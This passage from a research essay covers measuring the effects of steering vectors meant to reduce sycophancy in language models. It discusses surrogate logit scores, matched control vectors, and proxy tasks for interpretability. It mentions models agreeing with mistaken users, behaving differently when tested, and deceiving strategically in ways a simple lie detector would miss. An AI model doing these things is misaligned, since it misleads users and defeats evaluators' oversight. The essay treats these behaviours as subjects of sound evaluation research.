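The two vectors are equally good at reducing sycophancy, but B makes the model less accurate than it was without steering. (The last column assumes that half the users are right.)

The target behavior is the complete answer the model writes with the decoding settings its users get. Researchers first check a judge's error rates on steered and unsteered text, then use the judge to label the answers.

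Next they calculate how many prompts a direct test would need. If steering fixes 15% of the answers to users who are mistaken and spoils 5%, the net gain is 10 percentage points, and about 155 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting it. They therefore have little reason to use a surrogate for a single vector. Testing all 200 would take 31,000 steered answers, each perhaps hundreds of tokens long, so the surrogate is worth using to choose which vectors to test directly.

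The surrogate is the logit of the option that agrees with the user minus the logit of the option that corrects the user. The researchers average it over both ways of assigning letters to the options, in case a vector promotes a letter rather than a meaning.

To test whether this score predicts the written answers, they draw 40 of the 200 vectors at random, including some that hardly change the logits, and generate full answers for each. They use the results to predict the effects of the remaining 160, pick the five most promising, and test those on new facts. This takes about 7,000 steered answers, less than a quarter of the number needed to test every vector. The predictions apply to vectors like the 40, so an ablation or a vector with a much larger coefficient would need separate validation.

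The researchers compare each of the five final vectors with matched controls, which are other vectors that disturb the model about as much. They also test each vector's exact negative, which should make the model more sycophantic. Finally, they test a vector with a known strong effect, such as one that switches the model from English to French, to check whether the setup can detect a real effect.

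The harm measures need to cover damage that an agreement score would not show. Besides agreement with true beliefs, the researchers record accuracy when the user states no opinion, the share of broken answers, refusals of harmless requests, and the quality of an unrelated piece of writing.

Finally, they state that they will reject the surrogate if the ten vectors with the best logit scores among the 40 don't reduce endorsement more than the other 30, or if more than one of the five finalists falls outside its 95% prediction interval. If the intervals are accurate and the errors are independent, the second result would happen only about 2% of the time.

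Either the vector or the surrogate can fail while the other works. If the researchers use the surrogate to predict a fall of 3 points and then measure the same fall, the surrogate worked but the vector isn't good enough. If they predict a fall of 10 points and measure 30, the vector is excellent but the surrogate is unreliable.

### Why tuning on the surrogate weakens it

Researchers usually choose a layer and coefficient by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best score. That score is weaker evidence about behavior than the same score from a setting they fixed in advance.

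Suppose each candidate's effect on the option score has two unrelated parts. One carries over to written answers, and the other, such as a push toward a letter, works only when the prompt lists options. Both parts average zero across candidates, each with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The best of 100 candidates then raises the score by about 3.5 logits, of which only about 1.8 carry over. Testing that candidate on held-out questions in the same format wouldn't reveal the problem, because the score would again rise by about 3.5 logits. Even if none of the candidates affected written answers, the best one would still raise the score by about 2.5 logits.

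The prediction can still be accurate after selection. Someone who knew from a random sample of vectors that half of the effect carries over would correctly expect 1.8 logits' worth. The prediction fails when tuning produces interventions unlike those in the sample, for example when the researcher keeps raising the coefficient as long as the score improves.

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, argues that a surrogate stays useful under optimization only as long as each improvement in it brings a matching improvement in the target, regardless of how well the two correlate. The talk compares optimizing a surrogate to the Watt governor, a device that adjusts an engine's steam supply to match demand, because both rely on feedback.

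An invented example shows the difference:

| Steering coefficient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in option score (logits) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fall in sycophantic answers (points) | 8 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 24 | 22 |

A researcher who tunes on the option score will choose a coefficient of 6, where the model is more sycophantic than at 5, even though the correlation of 0.87 between the two rows would seem to support the surrogate. The choice depends on the last step, so the researcher should generate full answers at the chosen coefficient and at the settings next to it.

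### SteerCheck's blind coefficients

It's also possible to choose the coefficient without looking at the behavior. In Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, the researchers audit steering vectors this way. They steer the model on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with sycophancy, and adjust the coefficient $c$ of a vector $v$ until the average disturbance

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{cv}(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

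is between 0.09 and 0.11. Here $p$ is the unsteered model's distribution over the next token and $p_{cv}$ the steered one, and the average covers 16 tokens per prompt. Each control vector gets its coefficient by the same procedure.

A more common method gives the controls the same length as the steering vector, as in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026). But vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Matching on $\kappa$ is fairer, though two vectors that disturb the model equally on neutral prompts may still disturb it unequally on others.

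Luo and colleagues tested a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. It moved the logit difference between two answer options by 4.23 in the intended direction. They compared it with 320 controls of each of three types:

| Control vectors | 95th percentile of their effects | Controls that beat the vector | Controls with an overlap of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
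| Random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Vectors built from the same prompt pairs, with the sign of each pair chosen at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

Random directions produced about a quarter of the vector's effect on average, so part of the 4.23 isn't specific to sycophancy. The vector's effect was clearly larger than theirs, but it narrowly missed the strict threshold against the random-sign controls.

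That near miss is hard to interpret because many of the controls still pointed largely in the vector's original direction, although random signs are supposed to remove the concept from it. All four controls that beat the vector had an overlap with it of at least 0.80, where 1 means the same direction. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how much the controls overlap with the vector being tested.

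They repeated the audit in three models with statements from a fact-checking dataset. The logit difference rose by 0.37 in Qwen but moved the wrong way in Gemma. Steering didn't reliably increase the share of correct choices in any of the three models.

They also tested two models on 64 facts, each presented once by a user who was wrong about it and once by a user who was right, and scored each model in two ways. Steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong. When the user was right, it worsened three of them, the exception being one of Qwen's two scores. These three declines suggest that steering had made the models more contrary, not more truthful.

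Three people then rated the written answers, and DeepSeek's improved more, although the option scores had favored Qwen. DeepSeek's answers gave the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and slightly more often when the user was right. Qwen's improved by 2 points with wrong users, which could easily be chance, and didn't change with right users. A researcher who used only the option scores would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models. The test was small, with 64 facts, and nearly all answers were cut off at 64 tokens. An automatic judge's ratings matched the human ratings too poorly to extend the result.

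### The case for sensitive scores

Researchers who study mechanisms can reasonably object that a model's written text is often too coarse to show which components contribute to a computation, for example when backup heads compensate for a disabled one.

Medical researchers accept the same argument. As one example of a legitimate reason to use a surrogate, Manyara and colleagues cite a trial that measured how much blood flow to the heart can increase. Its investigators wrote that such measures "cannot replace outcome trials" but can give insight into how a drug works. A patching study that included a similar sentence would not need a behavioral test. The argument no longer holds if the study's title says that the component controls honesty.

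The number of prompts a direct test of behavior needs depends on the size of the effect. Under the assumptions in the sycophancy plan, 155 prompts are enough to detect a change of 10 points, but detecting a change of 2 points takes about 3,900. Direct tests are therefore practical for the large effects that most claims about steering involve. They become less practical for small effects and for behavior that is rare but serious, where a change from one answer in 10,000 to one in 1,000 could matter a great deal. A sensitive score is most useful in those cases, but also hardest to validate.

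### Proxy tasks and how to notice when they fail

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind also wants research to depend less on technical scores, but it doesn't insist on measuring the final goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that each project have a "North Star", a meaningful step toward making advanced AI safe, and a proxy task that measures progress toward it on today's models. For example, if the goal is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behavior in one current model. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress toward the goal.

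The team's argument comes partly from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can interpret, and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed the activations with few features. The scores improved, but it wasn't clear how much a given improvement mattered. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

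A proxy task is itself a surrogate, so it has the same problems at a larger scale. The team warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. It advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could diverge from the goal.

Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the approach but considers this advice insufficient, and asks "how do you know when a proxy has stopped tracking?" Looking for flaws in your own proxy is a good habit, but it isn't a method for detecting failure. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, similarly think AI oversight in general should be able to detect when its own measurements are becoming less accurate.

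Success on one proxy task may not carry over to another. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested three tools that read a model's activations. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, where investigators examine models that researchers have deliberately fine-tuned. In this study, an AI agent read a transcript of unexpected behavior and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behavior. The researchers could check every prediction by making the change and sampling 30 responses. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone.

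This doesn't show which proxy is closer to real use. Karvonen and colleagues note that the behaviors they tested were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, while Anthropic uses the tools on more complex behavior, and often to learn what the model believed rather than what caused its action. They still conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive. The earlier successes might have seemed sufficient without the second task.

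Random checks of the target, like those in Schultzberg's simulation, would answer Amer's question for behavior that today's models already show. Researchers can't sample future models yet, but they can at least use several proxy tasks with different weaknesses and write down what each one predicts about the next model before it is available. They can then check the predictions against that model and drop the proxies that failed. A proxy that passes could still fail on the model after that, particularly if developers have started training against it.
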